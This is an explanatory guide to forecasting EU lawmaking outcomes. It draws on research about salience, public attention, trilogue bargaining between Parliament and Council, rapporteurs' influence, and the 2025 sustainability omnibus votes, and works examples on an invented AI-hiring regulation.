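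Both views can be correct if they describe different kinds of caring. A government that cares about a particular clause will spend favours and ministers' time on it, and others may give way. A government that cares about getting any deal at all is less credible when it threatens to walk out. *Success Despite a Deadlocked Council* (Broniecki, Obholzer and Reh) treats salience and impatience as separate variables. A forecaster should also ask separately how much a government minds losing on the register and how much it minds if the whole regulation fails.

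### Do governments that care more get more?

If caring about an issue gave governments more influence over it, they should end up closer to their positions on the issues they care about most. Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues tested this in *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, using 39 disputes from 2010 to 2015. They scored a government 100 if the outcome matched its initial position and 0 if the outcome was at the opposite end of the scale. They rated salience, or how much a government cared about an issue, from 0 to 10.

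Each extra point of salience was associated with 0.6 points more success, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When only exact wins were counted, the association was slightly negative. In the same analysis, sharing the Commission's position was associated with about 30 points more success. Franchino and Mariotto also found no effect of salience in their study of fiscal rules, although Golub lists several earlier studies that did find one.

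Germany was among the least successful governments in these talks by this measure, which fits the impatience argument. One explanation Lundgren and colleagues consider is that everyone knew Germany could not let the euro fail. They also point out that Germany often took extreme positions, which would lower its score regardless of what it cared about.

Some studies calculate a government's loss by multiplying its distance from the outcome by its salience, or how much it cares about the issue. Golub uses this measure to compare countries. In a dispute over honey labels, Germany ended up 60 points from its position and Portugal only 20, but Golub counts Portugal as the bigger loser because it cared about the issue and Germany hardly did. The measure is sensible for judging who has reason to be unhappy, but it can't show whether caring brings success, because caring more increases the loss by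 definition. A government 30 points from the outcome has a loss of 12 if its salience is 0.4 and 24 if its salience is 0.8.

Salience can improve a model's predictions even though a change in one government's salience has little effect on the outcome. Suppose 29 actors have equal power and a salience of 0.5, and one of them is 50 points away from the average of the rest. In the compromise model, doubling that actor's salience raises its share of the weight from 1/29 to 2/30, which moves the predicted outcome about 1.6 points toward its position.

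Movement in the outcome = 50 × (2/30 − 1/29) = 1.6 points.

Lundgren and colleagues estimate 2.9 points for the same step, from 5 to 10 on their scale, with a 95% range from about −5 to +11. This result is consistent with both the compromise model and no effect. A regression on a few hundred observations would be unlikely to detect an effect of 1.6 points when outcomes vary across the whole scale.

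Salience has more effect when whole camps differ in how much they care. If ten of the 29 actors share a position 50 points from everyone else's and all ten double their salience, the outcome moves by 8.4 points. In the honey dispute, for example, southern governments wanted labels to name the region of origin and cared a great deal, while northern ones wanted no compulsory label and cared much less. The outcome was 80 on a scale where 100 was the southern position. A forecaster with little time for interviews should find out whether one side cares more than the other, and needn't worry much about each country's exact rating.

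### What public attention does

Public attention could strengthen a government in negotiations. If a minister can say that voters or parliament at home would never accept a compromise, other governments may have to concede instead. The evidence for this in ordinary EU lawmaking is weak. The Nash model with domestic constraints was less accurate than the symmetric one, and Lundgren and colleagues found no reliable advantage for governments with Eurosceptic voters or strong parliaments. However, neither study measured attention to the particular dispute, which could matter because a minister's warning that parliament would reject a compromise is more believable when parliament is visibly angry.

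Public attention can also change a government's position. According to Wratil, in *Governing Europe for the people*, governments follow domestic opinion on left-right disputes most closely when a national election is near. On disputes about how much power the EU should have, they do so when EU issues are prominent at home. The election calendar is therefore worth checking when governments disagree about what audits should cost employers, while the prominence of the EU in domestic politics matters more when they disagree about whether Brussels or national authorities should supervise the audits.

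Wratil also finds that final EU policy is closest to the views of publics that have clear opinions and care intensely. This links public salience to policy content, although the link might arise partly because governments and their voters share economic interests.

Whether a proposal survives depends partly on what the public attention is directed at. Reh and colleagues argue that the Commission wants to protect itself as an institution, which should lead it to drop proposals when the public turns against the EU. They argue that it also wants to deliver policies that people notice, which should lead it to keep a proposal that is in the news.

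In their data, as expected, withdrawal announcements were more likely when Euroscepticism was higher and less likely when a file got more press coverage. Each additional percentage point of Europeans who called EU membership a bad thing multiplied the odds of an announcement by 1.35, which would raise a 4% annual risk to 5.3%. Doubling a file's press coverage cut the odds by about 40%, which would lower the same risk to 2.4%. Both effects were small compared with that of the file's age. Going from the lowest to the highest value in the data changed the probability of an announcement by 6 percentage points for Euroscepticism, 4 for press coverage and 83 for age.

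Both results are weaker than they look. The Euroscepticism figure has only one value per year, about a dozen in all, so anything else that changed in those years could explain the result. The coverage result appears only under Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission, which took office in 2014, and not under its predecessor. And if passing a law generates headlines, some of the coverage that appears to protect a law is a result of its passing.

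*Agenda-setting under pressure* (Koop, Reh and Bressanelli, 2021) supports the finding on attention but not the one on Euroscepticism. It examined which proposals the Commission declared to be priorities between 1999 and 2019. The Commission favoured issues that mattered to citizens, and Euroscepticism did not hold it back. Perhaps Eurosceptic pressure leads the Commission to withdraw more of its old proposals without changing what it most wants to pass.

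It is harder to establish whether attention slows agreement. Broniecki and colleagues argue that governments find it easier to agree when salience is low or impatience is high, because either can get them past a deadlock. By that reasoning, a scandal slows a file if it only makes governments care more about winning, but speeds it up if it also makes them impatient for a result. A correlation between coverage and delay would be weak evidence that attention causes delay, since long fights give journalists more to write about. Hoerner and Wratil, in *Issue Salience and Bargaining in the Council of the EU*, suggest that the number of issues competing for the public's attention may also matter.

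Publicity might help Parliament if governments don't want to be seen blocking a popular demand. But it could also help a government that has promised its own voters to resist. Data on withdrawals and priorities can't be used to tell which of these happens, because they cover what the Commission does with a proposal, not which side wins concessions.

### When attention jumps in the middle of a negotiation

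Suppose that during the trilogues on the hiring regulation, newspapers reveal that a popular system has been rejecting qualified applicants because of their age. A forecaster who only raises everyone's salience would miss most of the possible effects. The compromise model gives these predictions for the register when one input is changed at a time.

| Change after the story breaks | Prediction |
|---|---|
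| None | 62.9 |
| Bloc B's salience rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 62.2 |
| Bloc A's salience rises from 0.5 to 1.0 | 68.0 |
| Bloc B's position moves from 50 to 80 | 70.5 |
| Bloc B's position moves from 50 to 20 | 55.4 |

If B starts to care more, the outcome hardly changes, because B already wants something near the average. More interest from A has a larger effect, because A wants the fullest register and had been fairly indifferent. The outcome changes most when a government changes its position, and the direction of that change isn't obvious in advance. B might demand more openness after the scandal, or employers might persuade it that publishing test results would invite lawsuits. The first step is therefore to check the positions again, starting with governments that have an election coming.

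The effect of public attention also depends on which countries it comes from. A qualified majority requires both A and B, so public anger in B's countries could stop the law, while anger in C's countries could produce only a few votes against it. If news coverage instead makes failure embarrassing for everyone, C's threat to refuse becomes weaker.

To forecast the adoption date, it helps to write down the two ways negotiators could respond to the scandal. Before it, a forecaster might have put the chance of adoption by the end of next year at 80%. Afterward, there might be a 60% chance that the negotiators hurry, which would make adoption by then 90% likely, and a 40% chance that they refuse to compromise, which would make it 55% likely.

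Revised probability = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 76%.

The forecast barely changes, even though the file has become much less predictable. The next real signal, such as a new compromise text from the Council presidency or a minister's public refusal, should move the forecast a long way towards 90% or 55%. Press attention alone is no reason to expect a withdrawal, and if Reh and colleagues are right, it makes one slightly less likely.

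Public attention can also add a dispute that was not in the proposal. This happened in the AI Act talks when ChatGPT arrived, and in the talks on the 2025 proposals with the demand for a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. If the hiring scandal leads Parliament to demand that a person review every rejected application, the forecaster needs a new scale, the negotiators' positions on it, and a separate estimate of whether the clause will survive.

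## What happens in trilogues, and does Parliament or the Council gain more?

Parliament and the Council each bring a mandate to the trilogues, and the simplest forecast for any disputed article is the midpoint between the two. Most evidence puts the final text somewhat nearer to the Council's mandate. But the Council's advantage is smaller than the usual error of the bargaining models, and one study of formal negotiations found that Parliament won more often.

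### Inside the negotiations

Trilogues grew out of talks about the EU budget. Rugge (2025), in *A Historical Reconstruction*, traces them to 1975, when Parliament gained its first budgetary powers and a procedure for settling disputes with the Council. Trilogues spread to ordinary laws in the mid-1990s. The 973 held in the 2019–2024 term dealt with about 300 files, so a typical file needed three or four meetings.

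At a political trilogue, the shadow rapporteurs join the rapporteur, and the committee's chair or a vice-chair presides over Parliament's team. According to Del Monte, Parliament and the Council take turns hosting and chairing. Their staff hold technical meetings between the political ones, and while this is going on, political and technical staff from the two institutions also talk bilaterally.

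Everyone works from the four-column document. *Transparency and trilogues* describes it as the only jointly drafted record of progress. The three institutions' secretariats fill in the last column as the talks go on. An entry there can be wording that all sides accept or a compromise that only one side has suggested. For the invented hiring regulation, the document might look like this after the last meeting.

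| Article | Commission | Parliament | Council | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to applicants | Before screening | Before screening | Before screening | Before screening |
| Testing (Article 5) | Independent auditor, large employers only | Independent auditor, every system | Developers test their own systems | Developers test their own systems |
| Public register | Detailed | Detailed | Basic | Detailed |

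Staff could have filled in the row on notices at a technical meeting. The rows on testing and the register were linked, because Parliament gave up the auditor in return for the register. Negotiators tend to leave such points open until the last session, since a side that concedes the register in March has nothing left to trade for the audit in June. An outsider may therefore see months without progress and then a complete agreement overnight.

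*Bicameral Conflict Resolution in the European Union* (König, Lindberg and colleagues, 2007) describes a package on ozone pollution that Parliament and the Council settled in the Conciliation Committee after two readings. The Council wanted to let ozone exceed the target value on 25 days a year, and Parliament on only 20. The Council got its 25 days, and Parliament kept the target value at 120 micrograms per cubic metre, along with a duty to meet it by 2010 and a public review of compliance in 2020.

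Trilogue negotiators usually add little new wording. *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?* traced the words of 278 acts that went through trilogues between December 2012 and December 2018. About 63% of the words were already in the Commission's proposal, 33% came from Parliament's mandate, the Council's or both, and 4% first appeared in trilogue, though that last share reached 9% on employment files. These figures probably understate how much negotiators add, because the method looks for each word anywhere in the earlier documents, so a new clause made of old words counts as old. Still, they suggest a forecaster who has read the proposal and both mandates has usually seen most of the possible outcomes.

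### What outsiders can see

Those three columns are mostly public. Parliament publishes its mandates and the names of its main negotiators. In 2020 the Council promised to publish its own mandates and progress reports on trilogues. Since April 2024 a joint website, the EU Law Tracker, has shown each file's stage. Parliament's team must report back to its committee after every trilogue, although Del Monte cites research from 2019 that found that some teams skipped these reports or said little in them.

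The compromise column is harder to get during the talks, when a forecaster needs it. In 2015 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into trilogues. She found no maladministration but asked the institutions to publish meeting dates, agendas and opening positions before or soon after the talks began. She accepted that the institutions could withhold the four-column documents until the talks were over.

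EU judges went further in *De Capitani v Parliament*. The applicant had asked Parliament in 2015 for the working documents of ongoing trilogues, and Parliament released five tables in full and two in part. In 2018 the court ruled that an institution must consider each request separately and may refuse only if it is reasonably foreseeable that disclosure would actually harm its decision-making. A 2023 judgment applied similar reasoning to documents from the Council's working groups. But *De Capitani* took three years, longer than most negotiations, and an Ombudsman's inquiry that began in October 2023 concluded that the Council and Commission still withheld too much.

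Because of secrecy, outsiders can't see when a side abandons its mandate or which concessions depend on one another, and they often can't tell which governments are holding out. The models require this information as input. A separate Ombudsman's inquiry, opened in 2017, called it maladministration that the Council did not systematically record which governments took which positions in its preparatory bodies.

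The other evidence of what happens in trilogues is indirect. A presidency that asks the ambassadors in Coreper for a wider mandate expects to concede something, and journalists often learn what it is. The schedule of political trilogues also helps, because a meeting planned to run into the night suggests that the negotiators hope to finish.

### Which side ends up closer to the outcome

In theory the Council should have a large advantage. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision*, applied the Nash bargaining solution to the Conciliation Committee. The Council needs a qualified majority and Parliament only a simple majority, so the Council's pivotal member is usually closer to existing law and has less to lose if the talks fail. On the audit scale, existing law is at 0, the Council at 30 and Parliament at 100. Each actor's loss is its distance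 from the outcome, so for an outcome p between the two mandates, the Council gains 30 − (p − 30) and Parliament gains p compared with existing law.

Product of gains = p × (60 − p), which is largest at p = 30.

The Council has more influence than Parliament over the outcome. Averaging over many possible positions, Napel and Widgrén found that a small shift in the Council's position moved the outcome by 54% of that shift, while a small shift in Parliament's position moved it by only 4%.

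These figures are almost certainly too extreme, though they may still be right about which institution gains more. They are based on the assumption that the only consequence of failed negotiations is that the old law stays in place, and models with that assumption have predicted real EU outcomes badly. In *The distribution of power among EU institutions*, Costello and Thomson (2013) used data on actors' positions on many proposals from 1999 to 2009. They found that codecision had strengthened Parliament compared with the consultation procedure, but that the Council kept certain bargaining advantages and Parliament had not reached parity.

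The two main studies of conciliation reach different conclusions about who won. König and colleagues examined 73 disputes that the conciliation committee settled between May 1999 and July 2002. Interviewees placed each institution's position and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, and the institution closer to the outcome counted as the winner. Parliament won 56% of the disputes and the Council 26%, with 18% tied.

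Franchino and Mariotto (2012), in *Explaining negotiations in the conciliation committee*, compared the documents instead. They ran 179 of the 184 files that reached conciliation up to February 2012 through Wordfish, a program that places texts on a line according to how often they use particular words. The final text was closer to Parliament's version in only 54 files, or 30%. The choice of years explains little of the gap between this result and König and colleagues', because the share was still only 38% (33 of 86 files) in the 1999–2004 term, which includes all the disputes König and colleagues studied.

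Each method has an obvious weakness. König and colleagues interviewed only members of Parliament, their advisers and Parliament's own conciliation staff, who might remember Parliament's victories best. They checked their figures against the DEU data, which come mainly from officials on the governments' side. Of the 31 figures that appeared in both, 28 were within 25 points of each other, a generous margin. But the comparison showed no sign that the interviewees had exaggerated Parliament's success. On one clause in an education programme, the DEU expert recorded a complete victory for Parliament, while the interviewee from Parliament's side reported a draw.

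Wordfish, however, doesn't distinguish the words negotiators fought over from the rest of the text. In the ozone directive, the difference between 20 and 25 days is a single number, and a page of uncontested technical wording could easily outweigh it. Interviews about specific disputes are closer to what a forecaster wants to predict. Neither study measured the size of the victories, so small and large wins count equally.

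The two studies agree more about the conditions that help each side, and in both, Parliament did better when the Commission supported it. Franchino and Mariotto also found that Parliament's chance of winning was about 25 percentage points lower when the Council had to decide unanimously. They attribute the Council's advantage to the committee's membership. Every government has a seat, so the Council's negotiators can truthfully say that they have no room to move. Parliament's delegates only have to persuade a simple majority of their colleagues to accept the deal, and this greater freedom puts them under more pressure to concede.

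König and colleagues also estimated that Parliament's chance of winning rose from about 15% when its members were deeply divided to about 65% when they were united. Few of the 73 disputes involved a badly divided Parliament, so the lower figure is uncertain. Parliament did worse when a proposal involved several dimensions of conflict, as most AI and data laws do. The published coefficient implies that this lowered Parliament's chance of winning an otherwise even contest by about 27 percentage points, though the evidence for the effect is fairly weak.

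### Why amendment counts and distances can disagree

Many studies of Parliament's influence count how many of its amendments end up in the law. Suppose Parliament proposes 50 changes to the hiring regulation and the Council accepts 35, mostly definitions and details of the register. Parliament's success rate is 70%. But if one of the 15 rejected changes was the audit for every system, and the final text has self-testing instead, the Council got exactly what it wanted on the most important dispute.

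Parliament can also propose changes that it expects to give up later. That lowers its success rate without making it any weaker.

Counting words in the final law has a different bias because it misses deletions. In the study of 278 acts, 6% of the words came only from Parliament's mandate, 3% came only from the Council's, and 24% were in both. Parliament seems to contribute more by this measure, although most research on distances favours the Council. The study suggests that the Council mostly removes parts of the proposal because it is closer to existing law, so the count misses much of what it changes. However, the Council usually adopts its mandate after Parliament and may include some of Parliament's amendments, which then count as shared.

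Even the definition of an accepted amendment can change whether Parliament or the Council appears to gain more. Häge and Kaeding (2007), in *Reconsidering the European Parliament's Legislative Influence*, compared two transport directives that the Commission proposed on the same day in 2003. Parliament and the Council settled the directive on driving licences informally by second reading, while the directive on enforcing drivers' working hours went to conciliation.

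| What happened to Parliament's amendments | Driving licences, informal deal (93 amendments) | Working hours, conciliation (50 amendments) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 24% | 12% |
| Largely adopted | 10% | 12% |
| Partially adopted | 11% | 22% |
| Modified | 2% | 0% |
| Rejected | 54% | 54% |

Häge and Kaeding conclude that Parliament does better in informal deals. It got 33% of what it asked for in the informal deal and 24% in conciliation, counting amendments that were "fully" or "largely" adopted as successes. The advantage disappears if partial adoption counts too, with 44% in the informal deal and 46% in conciliation.

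Distance is the better measure for a forecast on an issue scale, because the forecaster is predicting a position on that scale. Amendment counts are more useful for predicting how much of the text will change.

### Did informal deals shift power?

Häge and Kaeding's explanation is still plausible. The deputy ambassadors who represent the Council in conciliation also oversee dozens of working groups, while Parliament divides its work among some twenty committees with their own staff. The Council therefore has more reason to make concessions to get an early deal. But the institutions choose which files to settle early, and governments may choose the ones they care less about. Evidence from two directives isn't enough to separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the informal talks.

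*Power and transparency in political negotiations* (Broniecki, 2020) also found that Parliament gained influence, using a larger sample of matched files from 1999 to 2009. Broniecki argues that an actor is stronger when its opponent can't see what it would accept. Parliament normally debates and votes in public, so closed talks hide more about Parliament than about the Council, which was already secretive.

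Such a gain would no longer justify a special adjustment, since nearly every contested file now goes through trilogue. Forecasters now need to know which institution does better within trilogues, and studies comparing trilogues with the older procedure don't show this. Critics also feared that the few negotiators in a trilogue would write the law to suit themselves. Rasmussen and Reh (2013), in *The consequences of concluding codecision early*, found that early agreements were no closer than later ones to the views of the rapporteur's political group or the Council presidency.

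The Commission doesn't seem to have lost much either. Laloux's *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations* used Rauh's edit-distance data for 1,192 files from 1999 to 2016 and found that legislators changed about four fewer words per hundred in informal deals than in ordinary second-reading agreements. This comparison leaves out the 19% of files that passed at first reading without negotiation because nobody disagreed. Those files had hardly changed, and when they are grouped with the second-reading agreements, informal deals show about 12 more changed words per hundred than the combined group.

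This could mean that the Commission defends its text as well in trilogue as elsewhere or, as Laloux points out, that it never had much power to defend it anywhere. König and colleagues' results slightly favour the first explanation, because the Commission's support made a difference even in conciliation, where it has no vote.

### Presidencies in a hurry, and legal deadlines

Governments and journalists judge a presidency partly by how many deals it concludes in its six months. Of the six major digital laws passed between 2016 and 2024, three reached provisional agreement in June or December, the last month of a presidency. If the month made no difference, we would expect one, and three or more would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Six famous laws are a poor sample, but a file close to agreement in May is a reasonable candidate for June. If it misses June, the new presidency may need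 some weeks to take over. According to Rasmussen's *Early conclusion in the co-decision legislative procedure*, early agreement is also more likely when the two lead negotiators belong to the same party family.

It's less clear that a hurried presidency gives more away. In König and colleagues' data, the Council had a very strong interest in a quick decision in 21 of the 73 disputes, and Parliament did in 7. But impatience had no reliable effect on who won. The other governments have to approve the deal, and they may not share the presidency's hurry.

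The study of 278 acts is the only direct evidence on how the end of a presidency affects the text. It describes the result ambiguously, but its explanation implies that deals made late in a presidency kept less of the Commission's wording and took more from the mandates. The authors had expected the opposite. They suggest that presidencies try to conclude as many files as possible before their term ends, which may make the negotiations harder. An approaching European election made no difference to where the wording came from.

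A legal deadline is more powerful because it changes what happens if the talks fail. On the audit scale, the Nash solution is 30 if losses grow in proportion to distance, and about 38 if they grow with the square of distance. As with the register, when losses are squared, adding an equal loss from failure for both sides moves the prediction towards the midpoint, 65.

| Extra cost of failure for each side | Predicted outcome on the audit |
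|---|---|
| None | 38.3 |
| 10,000 | 55.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.5 |
| Without limit | 65.0 |

The deadline helps Parliament here because the Council can no longer easily do without a deal. It would help the Council if failure hurt only Parliament. Suppose an existing law makes audits compulsory from 1 August and the Commission proposes a two-year delay. If the talks fail, the audits start on time, so the institution that wants the delay most is under pressure, and the one that is content with the original date can demand something in return. The talks of April and May 2026 on postponing parts of the AI Act had a deadline of this kind. A forecaster therefore needs to know which side the deadline hurts before deciding which way to adjust the prediction.

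### How far to move from the midpoint

The conciliation studies allow a rough estimate of the correction. The estimate assumes that a win puts the outcome three-quarters of the way from the loser's mandate to the winner's, and that a tie puts it halfway. The average outcome, as a share of the distance from the Council's mandate to Parliament's, is then as follows.

König and colleagues: 0.56 × 75 + 0.18 × 50 + 0.26 × 25 = 57.5%.

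Franchino and Mariotto: 0.30 × 75 + 0.70 × 25 = 40%.

The three-quarters figure is a guess, and both studies concern a stage that Parliament and the Council no longer use. The DEU evidence is more favourable to the Council. Even after Slapin's correction for measurement error, Parliament had less than about half the Council's influence, which would put the average outcome no more than a third of the way from the Council's position to Parliament's.

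A reasonable default is to place the forecast 40 to 45% of the way from the Council's position to Parliament's, which moves it from the midpoint towards the Council by 5 to 10% of the gap. The gap on the audit is 70 points, so the forecast falls from 65 to between 58 and 61.5. This change is small compared with the method's usual error of about 20 points.

The details of a file can justify a larger move. If the Council needs unanimity, Franchino and Mariotto's estimate of 25 percentage points, on the same assumption about winners, implies a further shift of about 12% of the gap, or 9 points on the audit. A united Parliament with the Commission's support justifies a shift the other way, perhaps back to the midpoint or slightly past it. These adjustments overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the result.

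When negotiators settle several issues as a package, an average of the two sides' positions can be a poor forecast for a single article. Suppose the Council is at 0 and Parliament at 100 on two issues, and each side wins one. A forecast of 50 reflects the balance of power correctly but misses by 50 points on each issue. A forecaster who is 60% sure which side will win a particular issue can lower the expected absolute error from 50 to 40 by predicting that side's position. But this raises the expected squared error from 2,500 to 4,000, and choosing a side reduces squared error only when the forecaster is more than 75% confident.

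A forecast is therefore more useful if it gives a probability for each column of the four-column document. A forecast of 58 on the audit could stand for a 45% chance of self-testing, a 35% chance of an independent auditor for large employers, and a 20% chance of one for every system. A developer selling to large employers could then plan for a 55% chance of needing an auditor.

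## How much does the rapporteur matter?

Forecasts of a trilogue start from Parliament's mandate. The rapporteur helps write that mandate and then defends it against the Council. Most of the evidence suggests that a rapporteur's personal views change a law only slightly. The rapporteur's political group matters more, especially since the 2024 election, because the largest group can now choose between two majorities.

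### How a group gets a file

The groups on a committee compete for reports in a kind of auction. Each group receives points roughly in proportion to its size, and its coordinator bids them on the files it wants. A group that uses many of its points on one major law has to leave several smaller ones to its rivals. Yordanova notes that Parliament's Rules of Procedure do not formally govern the choice of rapporteur, so coordinators have a lot of freedom.

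The winning group's coordinator then picks the rapporteur. *Discretion and agency loss* (Obholzer, Hurka and Kaeding, 2019) found that coordinators tend to choose people who think as they do, rather than members who reflect the views of the group, the committee or Parliament as a whole. The coordinator's voting record is therefore a clue to the rapporteur's views even before the rapporteur is named.

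The auction also makes a rapporteur's influence hard to measure. A group bids most for the files it cares about, and would probably fight hard over them even if another group held the report. If the law ends up close to what the rapporteur's group wanted, that may be due to the group's effort rather than the rapporteurship. Some large files have two rapporteurs from different committees, as the AI Act did and the 2025 proposal to amend it does, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of either one.

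The other groups' shadow rapporteurs limit what the rapporteur can do alone, because they negotiate compromise amendments and tell their colleagues how to vote. According to Häge and Ringe (2020), they also shape those colleagues' votes by how they present a proposal, and Council presidencies seek them out as contacts. The committee chair schedules the votes and presides over Parliament's team in trilogue, but the rapporteur leads the negotiations, so the chair has more control over timing than over wording.

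These checks used to be weaker. According to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), negotiating teams originally did not include the shadow rapporteurs and had no duty to report back to the committee. Studies of older negotiations may therefore overstate what a rapporteur can do today.

### Writing Parliament's position

Costello and Thomson (2010), in *The policy impact of leadership in committees*, tested whether rapporteurs pull Parliament's official position towards their own. The median member had the strongest influence on that position. Rapporteurs had an effect in two situations: under the consultation procedure, and when Parliament and the Council reached an early agreement under codecision. In those cases they mainly served national interests rather than those of their political group.

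Early agreements are now normal, so a forecaster can't use the general result to dismiss the rapporteur. The finding about national interests can also inform a forecast. If the rapporteur on the invented hiring regulation comes from a country whose government opposes compulsory audits, the draft report may be weaker on audits than the group's manifesto suggests.

But the draft has to get through the committee before it becomes a mandate. In *Shadows as leaders*, Steinecke (2022) followed 1,524 committee amendments and found that shadow rapporteurs shaped the committee's report. Steinecke argues that this reduces the risk of a rapporteur pursuing private aims in trilogue, because the mandate already contains what the other groups want. Research on the plenary stage has found that members adopt more of a committee's report when the rapporteur is an expert on the subject.

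### Bargaining with the Council

A rapporteur who can't make concessions may get a better deal than one who can. In *The nexus of bicameralism*, Costello and Thomson (2011) describe the negotiations as a two-level game, in which each negotiator bargains with the other side but needs approval from their own institution. They found that Parliament's strength depended on how credibly its rapporteur could claim to be constrained by the chamber.

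On the audit scale, existing law is at 0 and the Council's preferred outcome is 30, so the Council prefers any new law below 60 to keeping existing law. If the rapporteur would accept 40 and the plenary will follow the rapporteur, the Council can offer 40. If the plenary would reject anything below 55, and the Council believes this, the Council will offer 55. If the plenary's minimum is 65, there is no deal. The plenary's constraint helps Parliament only if it leaves some outcome that both sides prefer to failure.

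The threat is hard to make credible, because a Parliament that wants audits would be rejecting 50 and getting 0. It is more credible when it comes from a large group whose votes are needed to pass the deal. Research on the Conciliation Committee found that Parliament did better when its rapporteur came from a large party, and a broader study of the 1999–2004 and 2004–2009 Parliaments found the same.

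That study covered 16,939 amendments to 350 codecision files. It gave Parliament full credit for each amendment the Council accepted completely, and 0.75 or 0.5 for those the Council accepted partly or in principle. It then compared Parliament's success rate with the traits of the rapporteur and of the committee's members. The table gives the estimated change in that rate, in percentage points.

| Trait | 1999–2004 | 2004–2009 |
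|---|---|---|
| Rapporteur belongs to a large group | +6.5 | +8.1 |
| Rapporteur's national party is in government | −7.1 | No clear effect |
| Rapporteur has outside expertise in the field | −11.2 | No clear effect |
| Rapporteur is as far as possible from the Council on EU integration | About −13 | No clear effect |
| Each year the rapporteur has served in Parliament | No clear effect | −1.1 |
| Committee is as far as possible from the Council on left-right issues | No clear effect | About −35 |
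| All committee members have outside expertise, compared with none | +17.9 | +56.5 |

The rapporteur's traits mattered most in the first term and the committee's in the second. The researchers attribute the shift to closer supervision of rapporteurs. In 2004 Parliament adopted guidelines that made the committee's amendments the basis for negotiations and required rapporteurs to report back regularly.

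The negative effects of expertise and government ties are surprising. The researchers suggest that experienced negotiators overreach and get less as a result. Coordinators may also be giving the hardest files to their most experienced members, who would then have lower success rates even if they negotiated well.

The large committee effects also call for some caution. They come from 141 observations, versus 399 in the earlier term, and they describe a change from no experts to only experts, which no real committee goes through. The estimate implies a gain of about 6 points if the share of experts rises from 30% to 40%.

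A more serious problem for forecasting is that the study left out informal early deals, which are now the norm. Costello and Thomson found that it was in early agreements that rapporteurs had influence under codecision. The study's evidence that committees had taken over from rapporteurs therefore comes from the kind of negotiation where rapporteurs were already weaker.

Earlier DEU datasets treated Parliament as a single actor, but Bicchi and Arregui's DEU IV records the positions of its party groups, so researchers can compare the outcome with what the rapporteur's own group wanted. Their paper *Institutional vs partisan interest* applies this approach to 30 files from the 2019–2024 term. Earlier research showed that rapporteurs sometimes use their position to shape outcomes in their own favour instead of defending the mandate. Bicchi and Arregui examine when this happens, considering,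 among other things, the capabilities of the shadow rapporteurs, the size of the majority behind the mandate and the rapporteur's experience.

Such comparisons are easiest to interpret when the position of the rapporteur's group is further from the Council's than the mandate is. Suppose that on audits the mandate is at 100, the Council is at 30 and the rapporteur's group is at 70. An outcome of 65 would suit the group, but it is also the midpoint between the mandate and the Council's position. If the group were at 100 and the mandate at 70, the midpoint would be 50, so an outcome of 65 would be much better evidence that the rapporteur had pulled the result towards the group.

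### A rapporteur with two majorities

For most of Parliament's history, a rapporteur needed the support of the political centre. CEPS's *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026) explains that the two largest groups, the centre-right EPP and the centre-left S&D, had a majority on their own until 2019. They have had one with the liberal Renew group since then, but since 2024 the EPP can also form a majority with groups to its right.

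*Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament* (Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas, 2026) gives the political groups' sizes in July 2025 and measures how differently the groups voted in 221 roll calls during the term's first year, on a scale where 0 means identical voting.

| Group | Seats | Voting distance from the EPP |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP), centre-right | 188 | 0 |
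| Socialists and Democrats (S&D), centre-left | 136 | 2.40 |
| Patriots for Europe, right-wing populist | 85 | 5.37 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), national conservative | 79 | 3.00 |
| Renew Europe, liberal | 75 | 1.38 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 53 | 3.45 |
| The Left | 46 | 4.70 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations, furthest right | 27 | 6.38 |

With all 720 members present, a majority is 361. The EPP, S&D and Renew have 399 seats, and the EPP and the three groups to its right have 379. The S&D, Renew, the Greens and the Left have only 310. An EPP rapporteur who can't agree with the S&D can therefore seek a majority with the groups to the EPP's right, but an S&D rapporteur usually needs the EPP.

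The "sustainability omnibus" of 2025 showed how much this can change a law. In February the Commission proposed to relax two directives, one requiring companies to report on sustainability and one requiring them to check suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses. The rapporteur was Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the EPP. The EPP, S&D and Renew agreed on 8 October to support his compromise, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Parliament rejects JURI committee proposal to start interinstitutional negotiations on Omnibus I*. The legal affairs committee adopted it five days later.

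On 22 October the plenary voted against opening negotiations on that text, by 318 votes to 309 with 34 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs to vote on simplified sustainability and due diligence rules in November* (2025). The three groups had 399 seats, so at least about 90 of their members must have voted no, abstained or stayed away. Nobody can say exactly who, because the three groups on the right had asked for a secret ballot. EUmatrix's *EP vote on simplification Omnibus, Due Diligence* explains that a fifth of members can force a secret ballot, even if others have demanded a recorded vote. EUmatrix thought the right was exploiting divisions within the S&D.

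All 20 challenges to committee mandates in the previous term had failed, but that record did not prove that mandates were safe. If every challenge had a 10% chance of success, 20 failures in a row would still happen 12% of the time.

The defeat allowed members to propose amendments in plenary. Warborn's amendments passed on 13 November with the votes of the EPP and the groups to its right. The European Parliament's *Corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements* (2025) records 382 votes for the amended text, 249 against and 13 abstentions. Semafor's *EU conservatives and far right team up to roll back climate rules* (2025) reported that this was the first time such an alliance had sent a major proposal to final negotiations.

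According to Agence Europe's *Omnibus*, the November text dropped the compulsory climate transition plans that the October compromise had kept. The October text and the Council had both required sustainability reports only from companies with at least 1,000 employees, but Parliament now asked to raise that minimum to 1,750. This reopened a point that had looked settled, and Parliament wanted less regulation than the governments did.

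Warborn was rapporteur for both texts, so a forecast based only on who he was would have been the same for each. He still had a lot of influence in November, because he wrote the amendments and his group had the votes to pass them with a different partner. He told Agence Europe that he had "tried to have a deal with the platform", meaning the centrist groups, but "it didn't work out."

The three weeks Parliament lost between the two votes hardly affected the timing. Parliament reached a provisional agreement with the Council on 9 December, and the plenary approved it a week later by 428 votes to 218, according to Agence Europe's *Final green light from European Parliament for first ‘omnibus’ simplification package* (2025). A forecaster who relied on the old coalition could have correctly predicted whether and when the law would pass while misjudging much of Parliament's position.

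### How often the centre still wins

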